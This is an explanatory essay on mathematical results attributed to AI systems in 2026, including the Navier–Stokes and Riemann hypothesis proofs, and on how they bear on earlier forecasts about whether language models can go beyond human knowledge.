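AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, provided the multiplications can use complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out its formulas.

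DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve then ran a long search, which worked because a computer could score every attempt immediately. Still, its method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications wasn't in any text the models had learned from.

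### OpenAI's proofs

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. The model seems to have combined published results in a way that nobody had tried.

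On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that this can happen. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

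OpenAI's staff began the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They gave an unreleased model every version of each open problem, and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without internal friction (viscosity). The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and used OpenAI's Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the project started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

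The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, a person thinks about 12.5 million tokens a year, so this amounts to roughly

130 billion ÷ 12.5 million ≈ 10,000 years

of working thought in under four days. Much of it was probably repetition or dead ends.

People had already come close to solving Navier–Stokes. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed it would be the next prize problem to be solved. Mathematicians told NPR in September that they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it, which makes it hard to say whether the proof contains a new idea.

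OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

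The rumours turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before its release. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Researchers now type unpublished ideas into chatbots, so even if an idea appears in no published text, a model may not have had it first.

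### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A specialist has to check each result that lacks a Lean proof before anyone can rely on it.

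One of OpenAI's preprints from this period is about the zeta function, whose zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with a real part arbitrarily close to 1, but OpenAI claimed that none has a real part above 7/8. An outside mathematician soon published another argument of this kind in *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026). The mathematician explained that the idea was their own and that they had improved a first proof written by GPT-6.1 Sol.

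OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another of the prize problems. The second half, called the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

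OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not yet shared. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The model seems to have supplied a huge amount of skilled labour for a plan that a person had already begun.

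### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of 1/2. If it is true, the primes deviate as little as possible from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that he had worked with an internal version of the model since 6 October.

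Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to check that this statement correctly expresses the conjecture. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this within a day. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved to never accept a false proof.

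On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it the next day. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page account of the ideas, with help from three AI systems, though some steps still lack a readable proof. The Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz has condensed the main argument into six pages.

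Alpöge has not received the prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

People contributed more here than they did to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested making this length the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked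 out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a Navier–Stokes result in which a fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

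### New ideas or known methods?

The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a new idea. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* outlines Rubinstein's 15-step explanation, which connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. Part of the argument constructs objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These two constraints are useful together. For example, a whole number from 0 to 99 that is divisible by 100 must be 0. Mathematicians have long used this kind of conflict in other proofs, so the new parts are where the objects come from and what they imply about the zeta function.

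The method may also work elsewhere, which would be another sign that it contains a real idea. On 29 November, the group Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to a wider family of functions. Its code compiles but assumes three outside results, which someone still has to check against the published theorems.

A proof found by search may still contain ideas. A program that tried every possible proof in order of length could in principle find any provable theorem, but there are far too many possible texts for it ever to reach an interesting one. OpenAI's agents wrote only about 10^11 tokens on Navier–Stokes, so they must have been very good at judging which approaches were worth trying. People also make mathematical discoveries by trying things that seem promising.

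These proofs don't test Zahavy's claim that models can't invent new axioms, because the proofs start from axioms that people already accept. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk.

### Disputed and failed research

Claims of discovery are harder to judge outside mathematics. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is about who found the system, which may well exist as described. If the group is right, at least part of the discovery was already in private human text. A proof checker can't resolve a dispute like this, because it checks only whether a claim is true.

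Kirgis and colleagues report a clearer failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In both case studies, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

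Two case studies can't support a general conclusion, and developers have since released stronger models. But the failure fits the earlier evidence about where reinforcement learning helps most. A computer can check whether an experiment's code runs, but it can't easily check whether the experiment answers the question or whether the question was the right one to pursue.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

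ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something that isn't in its training text. Each task is a small, unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a different harness. The standard harness works the same way for every developer's model, so 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores. The other harness lets a model use its developer's own tools for managing its context, and OpenAI had designed such tools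 for Astra.

Better context management raised the same model's score from 62.7% to nearly perfect, which supports Aschenbrenner's idea of hobbling. The result also weakens the claim that a model trained first on text can't learn from the consequences of its actions. It is weaker evidence about continual learning, since a model can learn a game from what is in its context and retain nothing afterwards. The games are also far simpler than the physical world, and Astra may have trained on similar ones.

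### What these successes can't show

All these systems relied on much more than text prediction. OpenAI trained Astra on images, audio and video as well as text, and used reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve used programs that scored its attempts. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes could run code and look things up, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. Alpöge, who guided Claude, had years of training in number theory.

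The results therefore show that a system built from human text can go beyond what people know, but they leave open whether text prediction alone could do so. To test that, a developer would have to give the same problems to the base model, without reinforcement learning, tools or feedback, and allow it a comparable number of tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published such a comparison for these proofs.

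But this gives little support to the idea that learning from human language limits models. Reinforcement learning works only when a model sometimes succeeds, and the model got that starting ability largely from text. If text had given models only a shallow imitation of mathematics, it is hard to see how practice could have turned that imitation into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a few years.

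### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. In *Situational Awareness*, he based this partly on two trends. The computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of training methods had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year. Over four years, these trends multiply to

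10^(0.5 × 4) × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 10,000

He expected about 100,000, which requires at least one of them to speed up. He thought this would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, plus gains from unhobbling.

The forecast can't be judged yet because 2027 hasn't begun. In mathematics, models have already gone further than he predicted, advancing from the level of a bright high-school student to solving problems no one had been able to solve. But in AI research, the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues could do the engineer's part of the work but not the researcher's, so his forecast may come true for engineering before it does for research.

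One of Aschenbrenner's smaller forecasts came true quickly. GPQA is a set of science questions on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60%, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, six months after he wrote.

He also recalled a forecast that was too pessimistic. In 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a test based on high-school competitions. The paper that introduced the test said that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field probably needed new algorithms. Professional forecasters also expected slow progress. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range.

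This case bears more directly on text prediction than the proofs of 2026 do. The model that reached 50% was Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its reasoning and took the most common of many answers, but it had no reinforcement learning. Its ability came from predicting text that people had written, although the sceptics could say that chain of thought was the new method they had asked for.

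### LeCun's forecasts

LeCun's most specific predictions have done badly. GPT-4 could soon handle his example of an object on a moving table. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he also gave a mathematical reason why language models would go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

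(1 − e)^n

Even if e, the chance of an error at each token, is only 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. LeCun acknowledged that the independence of these errors was a strong assumption.

Reasoning models now routinely write more than that and reach the right answer. The formula fails because a model can recover from most mistakes in a chain of thought by noticing them and starting again. OpenAI's agents averaged about 13 million tokens each on Navier–Stokes, and only one line of work had to succeed. Errors still accumulate in long tasks that offer no good way to detect them, so the argument partly holds for those tasks.

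His broad prediction that language models won't lead to real intelligence has not been disproved, partly because it has no deadline and people disagree about what real intelligence is. Dina reports that he was still making it in July 2026, while calling the models useful. A fair test would need a physical task, such as driving, and a date, both chosen in advance.

### The predicted plateau

Cotton-Barratt's prediction that base models would level off near human ability is still open, because the systems that produced the new proofs did more than imitate. In 2023, a reader replied to him that training with proof checkers such as Lean might take models far beyond human ability in mathematics, which now looks like one of the better forecasts from that year.

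Cotton-Barratt seems to have been wrong to expect slower progress from other methods, at least in mathematics. Only six months separated the unit distance result from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also expected teams of people and AI to do much better than fully automated systems for some time. The Riemann proof fits that forecast, since it came from one mathematician working closely with Claude. However, OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes with little mathematical help from people.

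Witten told Mint that the model could draw on Balaban's work when it proved that Yang–Mills theory is sound, but that he knows of nothing similar for the mass gap. He guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution is far off. His forecast could help to distinguish skilled use of human methods from ideas that go beyond them. If a model solves the mass gap problem soon, the lack of a human plan to follow will look like much less of a limit.
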